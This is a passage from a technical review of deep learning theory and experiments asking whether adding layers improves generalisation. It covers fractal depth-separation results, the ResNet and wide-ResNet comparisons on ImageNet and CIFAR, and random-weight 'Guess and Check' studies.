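Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested the third premise on fractals, where they could control how badly a shallow network does. Their simplest case is the Cantor set, built by deleting the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. Half of the examples are positive and come from the pieces that remain, and the other half are negative and come from the gaps. A ReLU network of depth 2n + 1 and width 10 can classify them perfectly, because each block of layers folds the two halves of the set onto each other,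 much as the tent map does.

The error of a network with too few layers depends on how the negative examples are distributed over the rounds. A network that has only enough layers for the first j rounds can classify every example correctly except the negative ones from later gaps. If there are five rounds and the negative examples are spread evenly over them, a network that handles two rounds has an error of 30%. If the negative examples all lie in the gaps from the last round, the same network has an error of 50%, no better than guessing. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz call the first distribution "coarse" and the second, which has the stronger depth separation, "fine".

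They proved that gradient descent fails on the fine distribution. The theorem assumes small random starting weights and biases of ½. Let the network have depth t and width k, and let δ be the allowed probability of an exception. If some whole number below n exceeds

log(4tk²/δ) / log(3/2)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the slope of the expected loss is exactly zero for every weight at the start, and the error is ½. With 50 rounds, for instance, a network of depth 101 and width 100 has ten times the width it needs to represent the answer, yet it starts on flat ground with a probability of at least 99%.

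This is because the pieces left after many rounds are so short that a randomly initialised network almost never bends inside one. The network is therefore linear on nearly every piece. Positive and negative examples are equally common and symmetrically placed on each piece, so their effects on the weights cancel. Random sampling of examples can still move the weights, but the loss is so flat that Malach and Shalev-Shwartz consider progress very unlikely. The example is extreme, since each piece is about 10⁻²⁴ long after 50 rounds, and ordinary computer arithmetic cannot tell apart two numbers near 1 that are this close.

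Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's experiments used milder fractals. On a two-dimensional Cantor set with five rounds, they trained networks of various depths and widths on 50,000 examples. With the coarse distribution, deeper networks were more accurate and used their parameters more efficiently, and a wide enough network of depth five had almost no error. On a different fractal with six rounds and a fine distribution, networks of every depth tested stayed just above 50% accuracy. On the Sierpinski triangle, however, wide networks did equally well on both kinds of distribution. The accuracies are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest that the network reached on the test data at any point in training.

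Malach and Shalev-Shwartz found the coarse pattern on CIFAR-10, where shallow networks were fairly accurate and adding depth improved accuracy gradually. They conjectured that, in general, if the error of shallow networks is exponentially close to ½, gradient-based training of a deep network will fail too.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this rule in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit cube and depth-three networks predict the target only negligibly better than a constant, even when their width grows faster than any polynomial. Then gradient descent on a deep network of polynomial size barely reduces the loss in any polynomial number of steps. The gradient for each weight depends on how strongly the target correlates with some smooth function of the input. Wide depth-three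 networks can approximate such functions, so if these networks can't predict the target, the functions barely correlate with it and the gradients must be tiny.

The theorem covers a classification version of Telgarsky's sawtooth. A deep network can represent it exactly, but gradient descent from a standard random start cannot learn it. Malach and colleagues conclude that there are essentially "no target functions which are both efficiently learnable, and 'truly deep'".

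They also return to parity, this time over an unknown subset of the bits. A depth-two network of polynomial width can represent any such function, but no efficient algorithm that uses only noisy averages over the data, instead of individual examples, can learn the class.

The proof for gradient descent assumes exact gradients, a fixed number of inputs and a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes the ReLU. Extending it to stochastic gradient descent would be much harder, because when each step uses one example, a suitably designed network can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. The proof also does not cover Eldan and Shamir's functions, which depth-two networks seem able to predict slightly better than a constant does.

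That last restriction still allows depth to improve accuracy a lot. "Slightly better" can mean 51% accuracy, and a deep network might go from there to 99% without contradicting the theorem or the conjecture. The theorem and conjecture do rule out learning the functions for which depth separation is largest. No one has proved that Safran's hierarchy is in that group, because its error bound allows the shallow network to remove up to half of a constant guess's error.

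### Does a compact representation need fewer examples?

The fourth premise is true under strict conditions. Take a classifier with p parameters, each stored in 32 bits. Once the architecture is fixed, at most 2^(32p) different networks exist. A particular network with a test error above ε has a chance of at most e^(−εn) of classifying n independent examples correctly. Adding up these chances over all the networks shows that, with a probability of at least 99%, every network that fits the data has a test error of at most

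(32p ln 2 + ln 100) / n

The deep network for the 20-fold sawtooth has 121 parameters. If the task is to decide whether the sawtooth is above or below ½, and such a network fits 100,000 examples, its test error is at most 2.7%. The equivalent shallow network has about 3.1 million parameters, and the same formula gives it a bound of 698, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A compact network can therefore need fewer examples, but only if training finds one that fits them, and gradient descent fails to do this on sawtooths with enough teeth.

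Practical networks are not compact in this sense. For the 10-million-parameter networks of Urban and colleagues, trained on 40,000 images, the formula gives more than 5,500. In the fractal experiments, too, networks succeeded only when they had many more parameters than the smallest network that could represent the answer. If depth helps networks like these to generalise, the explanation has to involve which functions training selects, and counting parameters cannot determine this.

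Ba and Caruana's speech results support the same conclusion. The shallow and deep networks trained on the original labels had the same number of parameters but different test errors. The small shallow network improved by 1.5 points when its targets changed from labels to the teacher's scores. Its size did not increase, so compactness cannot explain the improvement. The new targets may explain only part of it, because the training settings also changed.

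Counting units instead of parameters is even less informative. Yun and colleagues proved that a network with far fewer units than examples can fit even random labels.

Greater expressive power can also hurt generalisation, because a deep network that can represent a complicated correct function with few weights can represent many complicated wrong ones too. Raghu and colleagues measured this flexibility by moving an input along a curve and recording the length of the path it traces in each layer. In random networks, the length grows exponentially with depth, which also makes the output very sensitive to small changes in the input. Training on handwritten digits shortened the paths in networks with large initial weights but lengthened them in networks with smaller ones, so training doesn't simply use as much expressive power as the architecture offers.

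### The case for expressivity theorems

The best defence of this work is that a network cannot learn a target it cannot represent, whatever the data or the algorithm. Zhao therefore recommends reading depth separations as "lower bounds against a competing architecture class". On that reading, they show where shallow networks must fail, but a separate proof is needed to show that deep networks succeed.

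Ren and colleagues prove both parts of a depth separation for one class of functions. First, networks of any fixed depth, with smooth nonlinearities and limits on their width and weights, cannot approximate these functions well. Second, a deeper network can learn them efficiently with a specially designed layer-by-layer procedure. The first part is an expressivity theorem, and the separation depends on it.

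Their targets also fit the pattern Malach and Shalev-Shwartz found. With 1,024 input bits, one tenth of a typical target's variance comes from products of two bits, which a single hidden layer can compute. A shallow network can therefore do a little better than a constant guess, and the deep network learns by combining these products into larger ones.

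## The test accuracy of deeper image classifiers

Most of the evidence that extra layers help came from image recognition between 2012 and 2015, when the best networks grew from 8 layers to 152. Researchers tested them mainly on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 more for validation. In this section, ImageNet error means the share of validation images for which the network's top prediction is wrong. Few of the papers also reported training errors, so it is often unclear whether a deeper network fitted the training images better or generalised better from an equal fit.

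### Removing layers and adding them

AlexNet, an eight-layer network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, won the 2012 ImageNet contest. To test whether its depth mattered, they removed single convolutional layers. Removing any of the middle ones lowered accuracy by about two points, according to the passage quoted in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a blog post that shares the paper's title. They concluded that depth "really is important" for their results. But removing a layer also removes its parameters, and settings that suit eight layers may not suit seven. Without the training errors, it is unclear whether the drop reflects a worse fit to the training data or a wider generalisation gap.

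Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a control for size. Their networks read house numbers from photographs in a public dataset of about 200,000 house numbers, and an answer counted only if every digit was right. Accuracy rose with depth, and the deepest network, with 11 hidden layers (depth 12), read 96.03% of the numbers correctly.

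Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged either the convolutional or the fully connected layers of shallow networks without adding more layers, but none of these networks became as accurate as the deeper ones. Networks with three hidden layers began to overfit at around 20 million parameters, while those with 11 were still improving beyond 60 million. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the shallow networks' lower accuracy mainly to overfitting. If they were right, depth helped here by narrowing the generalisation gap, but they did not publish the training errors that would confirm this.

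The task may also favour depth more than most tasks do. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the early layers find and separate the digits and the later layers recognise them. It is also unclear whether the advantage would hold with more data. On an internal collection of tens of millions of house numbers, they saw no significant overfitting and used five convolutional layers instead of eight, but they had not tried eight on that collection.

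In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) varied depth more systematically on ImageNet. Their networks, known as VGG after their research group, all end in the same three fully connected layers and differ only in the convolutional layers before them. Each unit in a 3×3 layer takes input from a 3×3 patch of the previous layer's output, so stacking these layers enlarges the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a unit. A 1×1 layer adds depth without enlarging the receptive field.

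| Depth | Change from the row above | Parameters | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | | 133 million | 29.6% |
| 13 | two 3×3 layers added | 133 million | 28.7% |
| 16 | three 1×1 layers added | 134 million | 28.1% |
| 16 | the 1×1 layers become 3×3 | 138 million | 27.0% |
| 19 | three 3×3 layers added | 144 million | 27.3% |

Adding three 1×1 layers lowered the error by 0.6 points. Replacing them with 3×3 layers lowered it by another 1.1 points while the depth stayed at 16. So a good part of the improvement came from larger receptive fields, and perhaps some came from the four million extra parameters. The last three layers, which raised the depth to 19, brought no improvement in this test. When the training images varied in size, the 16-layer and 19-layer networks differed by only 0.1 points.

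The best evidence for depth in the VGG experiments comes from a comparison of two networks with the same receptive field. Simonyan and Zisserman took the 13-layer network and replaced each pair of 3×3 layers with one 5×5 layer, which left eight layers. The shallower network's error was "7% higher", which could mean seven percentage points or a relative increase of 7%, about two points. Either would be a substantial advantage for the deeper network. A shortage of parameters doesn't explain the difference, because the shallower network had about 1% more if its layers kept their widths.

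Simonyan and Zisserman could train the 11-layer VGG network from random weights, but they gave the deeper ones a head start by copying seven of its trained layers into them. They later found that a better choice of random starting weights made this unnecessary. They report no training errors, so their results also don't show how much of the gain came from fitting the training data better.

### The degradation problem

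In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that simply stacking more layers could increase training error. They trained "plain" networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, and versions of each with residual connections. The connections had no parameters, so the plain and residual networks of each depth were the same size.

| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
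| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual network | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The deeper, 34-layer plain network had a higher validation error than the shallower one, and its training error was also higher throughout training. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because an overfitted network has a low training error. The 34-layer network had the capacity to match the shallower one, since its extra layers could have passed their input on unchanged. Its deficit was therefore an optimisation error, meaning that gradient descent did not find weights as good as ones known to exist. He and colleagues called this the degradation problem.

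"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A plain 56-layer network had higher training and test errors than a 20-layer one, and at 110 layers the error stayed above 60%.

He and colleagues thought the problem was unlikely to be caused by vanishing gradients, a known difficulty in which the gradients used in training shrink towards zero as they pass back through many layers. Their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values over a batch of examples, and the gradients were normal in size. Training for three times as long did not remove the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but left the cause for later work.

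Residual connections reversed the ranking. The 34-layer residual network had a validation error 2.85 points below that of the 18-layer one, and a considerably lower training error. At 18 layers, the connections sped up training but barely changed the final accuracy. They therefore helped by letting gradient descent use the extra layers, not by improving generalisation at every depth. At least part of the 2.85-point difference came from better fitting, but the exact share is unknown because He and colleagues published the ImageNet training errors only as curves.

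Later measurements suggest that residual connections reduce the degradation problem without always removing it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports the training loss of simplified networks, averaged over ten random starts. Increasing the depth from 32 to 44 layers raised the loss from 0.13 to 0.46 in plain networks and from 0.055 to 0.083 in residual ones. The 44-layer plain network could train only with a step size a tenth of the others', which may explain some of its higher loss after the same number of passes through the data. More recently, *Sliding Networks* also reports a higher training loss for residual networks with 100 blocks than for those with 20.

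### From 34 layers to 1,202

He et al. then trained networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet. The parameter counts below come from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016). The 34-layer network is a slightly better version of the one above, with a few trainable shortcuts.

| Layers | Validation error | Parameters | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 24.52% | 21.8 million | 3.6 billion |
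| 50 | 22.85% | 25.6 million | 3.8 billion |
| 101 | 21.75% | 44.5 million | 7.6 billion |
| 152 | 21.43% | 60.2 million | 11.3 billion |

Going from 34 layers to 50 lowered the error by 1.67 points with almost the same amount of arithmetic, but it also changed the network's design. Both networks have 16 residual blocks. Each block in the 34-layer network has two 3×3 layers, while each block in the 50-layer network has one 3×3 layer between two 1×1 layers and outputs four times as many channels. From 50 layers upwards, the block design stays the same and the error keeps falling, but slowly. The last 51 layers lowered it by only 0.32 points while increasing the arithmetic by half.

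On CIFAR-10, the test error of residual networks fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.97% at 56. The published figure of 6.43% for 110 layers is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%. He and colleagues again gave training errors mostly as curves. In Li and Xu's 2026 sweep over the same range of depths, nearly all of the improvement came from a smaller generalisation gap, unlike on ImageNet, where better fitting clearly played a part. One likely reason is that CIFAR-10 is small enough for even a 20-layer network to fit almost perfectly, which leaves little training error for deeper networks to remove.

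With 1,202 layers, the test error rose to 7.93%. The network's training error was below 0.1%, similar to that of the 110-layer network, so it had generalised worse rather than run into the degradation problem. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting and suggested that 19.4 million parameters might be too many for such a small dataset.

Later results show that this explanation is incomplete. Huang and colleagues trained residual networks with stochastic depth, which disables randomly chosen blocks during training. This lowered the error to 5.23% for the 110-layer network and 4.91% for the 1,202-layer one, according to figures listed by Zagoruyko and Komodakis, so the deeper network now had the lower error. Zagoruyko and Komodakis reached 4.00% on CIFAR-10 with 36.5 million parameters, nearly twice as many as the 1,202-layer network has, using a penalty on large weights five times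 as strong as He and colleagues'. Whether 1,202 layers are too many for CIFAR-10 evidently depends on how overfitting is controlled during training.

### Wide residual networks

Zagoruyko and Komodakis asked whether the same number of parameters would give higher test accuracy in wider layers than in more layers. They trained residual networks of 16 to 40 convolutional layers, with up to 12 times the usual number of channels, and compared them with a thin network of 1,001 layers. They counted only convolutional layers, so their networks have at least one more layer of weights than the layer counts given below.

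| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 layers, usual width | 10.2 million | 4.92% | 22.71% |
| 40 layers, 4 times as wide | 8.9 million | 4.53% | 21.18% |
| 16 layers, 8 times as wide | 11.0 million | 4.27% | 20.43% |

CIFAR-100 is a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes. The 40-layer network also trained eight times as fast, because graphics processors can compute the channels of a wide layer in parallel but have to compute the layers one after another. Zagoruyko and Komodakis concluded that residual networks get their power mainly from the residual block and that "the effect of depth is supplementary".

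That conclusion is convincing for a choice between 16 layers and 1,001, but it goes too far for moderate depths. Their own results contain several pairs of networks with similar parameter counts and different depths:

| Dataset | Shallower network | Error | Deeper network | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 layers, 11.0 million | 4.81% | 40 layers, 8.9 million | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 layers, 17.1 million | 4.56% | 22 layers, 17.2 million | 4.38% |
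| CIFAR-10 | 28 layers, 36.5 million | 4.17% | 40 layers, 35.7 million | 4.66% |
| ImageNet | 18 layers, 25.9 million | 27.06% | 34 layers, 21.8 million | 26.77% |
| ImageNet | 18 layers, 45.6 million | 25.58% | 34 layers, 48.6 million | 24.50% |
| ImageNet | 18 layers, 101.8 million | 24.06% | 34 layers, 86.0 million | 23.39% |

On CIFAR-10, neither the deeper nor the shallower networks are consistently more accurate. With 10,000 test images, each error rate has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so only the difference in the third row is large by comparison, and it favours the shallower network. On ImageNet, the 34-layer network has the lower error in all three comparisons, twice with fewer parameters, and the amounts of arithmetic are roughly matched. Zagoruyko and Komodakis described these ImageNet results as similar, but two of the differences are 1.08 and 0.67 points, and the standard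 error is again about 0.2 points. On ImageNet, therefore, going from 18 layers to 34 seems to improve accuracy more than widening the network does.

Beyond 50 layers, adding depth no longer has an advantage over adding width. A 50-layer network with its inner 3×3 layers twice as wide had an error of 21.9%, against 22.16% for the 152-layer network, and took less time per batch. However, the wider network had more parameters, 68.9 million against 60.2 million.

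Depth also stopped helping at a fixed width, where adding layers makes the network larger. With eight times the usual width, the CIFAR-10 test error fell from 4.81% at 16 layers to 4.38% at 22, then rose to 4.66% at 40. These figures come without training errors, so the rise could be due to overfitting, mild degradation, or chance.

### What else changed with depth

Network size is the most obvious confound, and the number of parameters does not fully measure it. VGG's parameter count grew by only 8% between 11 and 19 layers, because most of the parameters are in the fully connected layers. But the number of multiplications per image, calculated from the layer sizes, rose from about 7.6 billion to 19.6 billion. In ResNet (the usual name for He and colleagues' residual network), both numbers nearly doubled between 18 and 34 layers.

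Receptive fields also grew with depth. In the last convolutional layer of the 11-layer VGG network, a unit can respond to a region of 134 × 134 pixels. In the 19-layer network, the region is 252 × 252 pixels, larger than the 224 × 224 image. A shallow network with small filters may therefore do badly because it has to classify an image from fragments, and widening its layers would not fix this. Receptive field size cannot explain much of the difference between the 18-layer and 34-layer ResNets, since the receptive field already covers the image at 18 layers.

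Normalisation mostly stayed the same within each paper but differed between papers. AlexNet used local response normalisation, which Simonyan and Zisserman tested on their 11-layer network and found did not help, with an error of 29.7% with it and 29.6% without. He and colleagues used batch normalisation throughout. Their 18-layer plain network had an error of 27.94%, slightly below the 28.07% they measured for the 16-layer VGG network, with about a twelfth of the parameters and less than an eighth of the arithmetic. Two networks of almost the same depth can evidently differ greatly in efficiency, so the fall in contest-winning errors from 2012 to 2015 is a poor measure of what depth contributed.

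The layout of the blocks also affects test accuracy. Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained four versions of a 40-layer network with the same number of parameters and changed only the number of convolutional layers in each residual block. The CIFAR-10 error was 6.69% with one layer per block, 5.43% with two, 5.65% with three and 5.93% with four. That range of 1.26 points is larger than most of the differences between depths in the tables above.

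Training settings can produce differences in error as large as those researchers attribute to depth. The 1,001-layer network's error was 4.92% with batches of 128 images and 4.64% with batches of 64. A simpler way of normalising the input pixels reduced the 16-layer wide network's error from 4.81% to 4.27%. Some settings also have to change with depth. For the 110-layer network, He and colleagues found their usual step size slightly too large to start training, so they began with a tenth of it.

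Urban and colleagues' experiment with matched parameter counts controlled for tuning best, because they searched for good settings at each depth. The advantage they found for four convolutional layers over one is therefore hard to attribute to size or tuning, though larger receptive fields may explain part of it. The experiments on very deep networks included no comparable search.

A small experiment from 2026 shows how little an untuned comparison can settle. *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?* trained the two networks described earlier, one with a single hidden layer and one with three, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. It trained each network once at every combination of two step sizes and two strengths of weight penalty.

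| Step size | Weight penalty | One hidden layer, test accuracy | Three hidden layers, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | none | 88.22% | 87.56% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 88.06% | 87.63% |
| 0.0005 | none | 87.68% | 88.77% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 88.52% | 87.90% |

The deeper network had higher test accuracy in only one of the four settings, but that setting gave it the lowest validation loss of all eight runs. Choosing each network's best setting by validation loss puts the deeper one ahead by 0.25 points, or 25 of the 10,000 test images. Changing the settings alone moved the deeper network's accuracy by 1.21 points. Each network was run only once per setting, without a fixed random seed, and the deeper one had nearly six times as many parameters, so the experiment gives no reliable estimate of depth's effect. Both networks also took each image as a list of pixels, so the results have no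 bearing on convolutional networks, for which the case for depth is strongest.

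## Comparing depths when every network fits the training data

When every network in a comparison classifies all of its training examples correctly, lower training error can't explain why one network has a lower test error than another. The networks may still differ in other ways.

Networks of different depths that all fit the training data may still differ in training loss. Once a network classifies every example correctly, doubling the weights and biases of its last layer makes its answers more confident and lowers cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, without changing any prediction. Gradient descent can therefore keep changing a network long after its training error reaches zero, and two networks with no training errors may be at very different stages of training. Deeper networks of the same width also have more parameters, and the best step size may change with depth.

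A network can fit a sample without being able to represent the target function. For example, a network with one input and a single hidden layer of 10,000 ReLUs can fit any 10,000 examples of the 20-fold sawtooth, but it cannot produce the function's million linear pieces. Part of a shallow network's test error may therefore be approximation error. Comparing only networks that fit the training data also excludes cases in which depth helps by improving the fit, as it did for residual networks on ImageNet.

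### Residual networks of 10 to 100 layers

In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021) trained residual networks on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of the training set. Each network has a convolutional layer, four stages of residual blocks and a fully connected output layer. Each block contains two convolutional layers, so a network with B blocks has depth 2B + 2. Width refers to the number of channels in the first stage, and the number of channels doubles at each later stage. The table shows five of the 18 depths, with parameter counts calculated from the layer sizes.

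| Depth | Blocks in each stage | Parameters at width 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.9 million |
| 18 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 11.2 million |
| 30 | 3, 4, 4, 3 | 18.9 million |
| 50 | 3, 4, 14, 3 | 30.7 million |
| 100 | 3, 4, 39, 3 | 60.2 million |

Every network trained for 500 passes through the data, with the same schedule of step sizes and with random crops and flips of the images. The loss was squared error, which does not have the scaling problem of cross-entropy. Nichani and colleagues report that all networks of widths 16, 32 and 64 reached a training loss near zero. As depth increased, the test loss first fell, then rose. They plotted the losses, averaged over three random starts, but did not publish a table of values.

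The deepest network has 12 times as many parameters as the shallowest, but size alone is unlikely to explain the rise in test error, because widening the networks also added parameters and lowered the error.

The position of the new layers is harder to rule out. All 35 blocks added between depths 30 and 100 went into the third stage, so this part of the curve covers only one way of deepening a network. In a single run at width 32, adding blocks to the third stage gave a higher test loss than adding them to the first. Nichani and colleagues suggest that a block adds more effective depth after the network has reduced the image's resolution. But a third-stage block also has 16 times as many parameters as a first-stage block.

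They found a similar pattern in plain convolutional networks, which had no residual connections and kept the image at the same resolution throughout. Beyond a certain depth, test accuracy dropped sharply and approached that of a wide fully connected network, sometimes falling below it. These networks were trained on cross-entropy, so the harm from added depth is not limited to residual networks or to squared error.

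In residual networks of width 8, test loss levelled off with depth instead of clearly rising, and training loss had not reached zero even at large depths. This fits the idea that extra depth hurts only once a network can fit the data. With 5,000 training images instead of 25,000, the test loss of networks of width 32 again rose with depth, though this was also a single run.

But some residual networks that fit CIFAR-10 do not show this rise. In Li and Xu's experiment, networks with 56, 74 and 110 layers all had zero training error, and the deepest had the lowest test error. Test loss and test error can move in opposite directions, which might explain some of the disagreement. The rise may also begin at a greater depth in some designs, since He and colleagues' 1,202-layer network had a higher test error than their 110-layer one, despite a similar training error.

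Nichani and colleagues attribute the rise to the capacity of deep networks rather than to difficulties in optimisation. A near-zero training loss rules out a failure to fit, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds an equally good function at every depth among those that fit the data. The cause could therefore be the architecture, the training method or both.

### A task where depth helps and a task where it hurts

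In *Is deeper better?*, Mori and Ueda (2020) used artificial tasks in which they could change the rule that determines the labels. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution, and the network has to assign it to one of two classes.

For a "k-local" label, only k of the numbers matter. In the 2-local case, the class depends on whether the product of two particular inputs, say x₁x₂, is positive or negative. The two inputs need not be neighbours. For a "k-global" label, every input matters. The 2-global label depends on the sign of a sum of d products,

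M = x₁₊ₐx₁₊ᵦ + x₂₊ₐx₂₊ᵦ + … + x_d₊ₐx_d₊ᵦ

where a and b are fixed shifts, written as subscripts, and positions beyond d wrap around to the start.

The networks were fully connected and used ReLUs. Mori and Ueda count only hidden layers. Depth here also includes the output layer, so their networks with one and seven hidden layers have depths two and eight. They searched for the best step size for each network and dataset, trained until the training error was exactly zero, and measured test error on 100,000 new examples.

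The networks of depth eight generalised better on the 2-local and 3-local tasks, while those of depth two generalised better on the 2-global and 3-global tasks. Mori and Ueda also varied the depth from two to eleven at a fixed width of 500, with 10,000 training examples. Test error fell with depth on the 2-local task and rose on the 2-global one. When k was one, a linear rule was enough for both kinds of label, and a network with no hidden layers did best.

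Parameter count cannot explain the advantage of deeper networks on local labels. On the 2-local task, a network of depth eight and width 100, with about 100,000 parameters, beat a network of depth two and width 2,000, with about a million. Expressive power cannot explain it either, because Mori and Ueda checked that a single hidden layer of roughly 10 to 100 units can represent the 2-local and 3-local rules almost perfectly. The shallow networks were much wider than that, so they could represent the rules but learned functions that generalised less well.

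Mori and Ueda suggest that depth helps here because small changes to an input can grow from layer to layer, an effect that Raghu and colleagues measured in random networks. Changing one relevant input by about 1 is typically enough to flip a local label, whereas flipping a global label typically takes a total change of order √d for d inputs, or around 10 for 100 inputs. Strong sensitivity to small changes therefore helps a network with local labels but hinders it with global ones.

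To test this idea, they trained networks of depths two and eight on random labels, then changed one input at a time and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same. The deeper network's predictions were less stable. Since the labels had no structure, the difference must come from the networks and their training. This result shows that deep networks tend towards more sensitive functions, but it doesn't show that this tendency causes the results on local and global labels.

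The ranking can also depend on the step size. On the 3-global task, with a width of 2,000, the deeper network did better at small step sizes, but the shallower one did better when each used its best step size. Using one small step size for every network would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion about depth, even if every network had zero training error.

Global labels also occur outside artificial tasks. The Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, represents a material as a set of spins that each point up or down. Mori and Ueda generated chains of 500 spins at two temperatures and trained networks to tell which temperature had produced each chain. The most informative feature is the chain's energy, a sum of products of neighbouring spins, which is a 2-global feature. With enough training examples, the depth-two network clearly outperformed the depth-eight network.

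Changing the labelling rule reversed the effect of adding layers, even though the inputs came from the same kind of distribution, the networks had the same designs, and all of them fitted their training data. This makes any general claim about depth hard to defend. Mori and Ueda expect local features to matter more in typical image classification, which would favour deeper networks, but their experiments do not test this.

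### Taking gradient descent away

None of these experiments separates the effect of the architecture from that of gradient descent. Guess and Check separates them by drawing random weights until a network fits the data, which in the experiments below means classifying every training example correctly. The accepted networks are a random sample of all those that fit, and the chance of drawing each one depends only on the distribution of the weights. Their average test accuracy shows how well a typical fitting network of that architecture generalises.

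The method is practical only for tiny training sets. Random guesses match 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 labels once in about 4.3 billion. A random network may have better or worse odds, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, used Guess and Check to challenge the view that networks generalise because of gradient descent. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to distinguish two classes of MNIST handwritten digits or two classes of CIFAR-10 images, using 2 to 32 examples. The network had over 10,000 parameters and could fit the training examples while misclassifying all 10,000 test examples. Nevertheless, the randomly drawn networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

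They explained this with the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among networks that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more of the space of possible weights than those that generalise poorly. If so, almost any method that finds a network that fits the data will probably find one that generalises well.

Chiang and colleagues sorted the networks into bands by training loss, after rescaling the weights, and compared only networks in the same band. The random networks were mostly in the bands with higher losses. In slides for a talk on the work, the researchers note that stochastic gradient descent would do "much much better" without this further adjustment.

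### The correction by Peleg and Hein

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the apparent similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which is large for this network. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its slope become tiny as soon as the network classifies every example correctly. Gradient descent then almost stops while the boundary between the classes is still very close to some examples.

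Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks per method and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, stochastic gradient descent averaged 83.6% test accuracy and random draws averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, stochastic gradient descent reached 96.3%. The change did not affect the random draws.

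Another experiment ran gradient descent from 500 random networks that already fitted the 16 training images. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. Training error was zero before and after, so the improvement did not come from correcting errors on the training images. For this task, then, a typical network that fits the training images generalises considerably worse than one that gradient descent finds.

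Peleg and Hein then compared the effects of width and depth on trained and random networks. Widening the networks improved those trained by gradient descent but made little difference to the random ones, so they attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent.

To vary depth, they started with a narrow LeNet of depth five and repeatedly removed the largest remaining layer. They published a total of 2,263 for the depth-four network on MNIST, but its layer sizes give 2,633, the figure used in the table.

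| Depth | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Parameters, MNIST | Parameters, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 198 | 350 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 469 | 659 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2,633 | 3,993 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4,753 | 6,653 |

For each depth and sample size, Peleg and Hein collected 100 random networks and 100 networks trained by gradient descent, all of which fit the training data. They repeated this with four different sets of training images, using up to 32 examples on MNIST and 24 on CIFAR-10. The random networks consistently became less accurate as depth increased. The trained networks stayed about as accurate on the easy task of telling 0 from 7, but on CIFAR-10 and the harder pair of 3 and 5, they lost accuracy much as the random ones did. Peleg and Hein plotted these accuracies but did not list the values. They found the same pattern in fully connected networks and in a small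 residual network, and for 0 and 7 also with 128 training images.

Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training data. Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that deeper networks produce more complicated functions, which overfit a small sample. Because depth affected random and trained networks similarly, they attribute the harm from added depth to the architecture.

That attribution is plausible but not proven. On MNIST, the depth-five network has 24 times as many parameters as the depth-two network, although the results for width suggest that extra parameters alone do no harm. In some cases, the random networks also got worse as depth increased while the trained ones did not. Gradient descent must have counteracted the architecture's tendency in those cases, so its effect there does depend on depth.

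Peleg and Hein "do not claim that increasing depth is always detrimental to generalization". They note that deeper networks can generalise very well with enough data, and they speculate that the same would hold for random networks, but Guess and Check is far too slow to test this. Theorems do not settle the question either. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove an upper bound on the error of random fitting networks that grows with depth, while results for simpler models favour greater depth.

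### From 30 training images to 600

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used the Wang–Landau algorithm to study random networks with larger training sets. Physicists developed the algorithm to count a system's states at each energy level. Drawing random networks until one fit the training data would be hopeless, because random guesses match 600 labels from ten classes with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

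The algorithm moves through the possible networks by changing a few weights at a time. It keeps a score for each combination of training and test accuracy, raises the score at every visit, and becomes less likely to return to combinations with high scores. Eventually it visits all combinations about equally often. Common combinations need higher scores to offset how often they would otherwise be visited, so the scores show how many networks have each combination. Among networks with no training errors, the counts peak sharply at one test accuracy, so nearly every such network drawn at random would have about that test accuracy.

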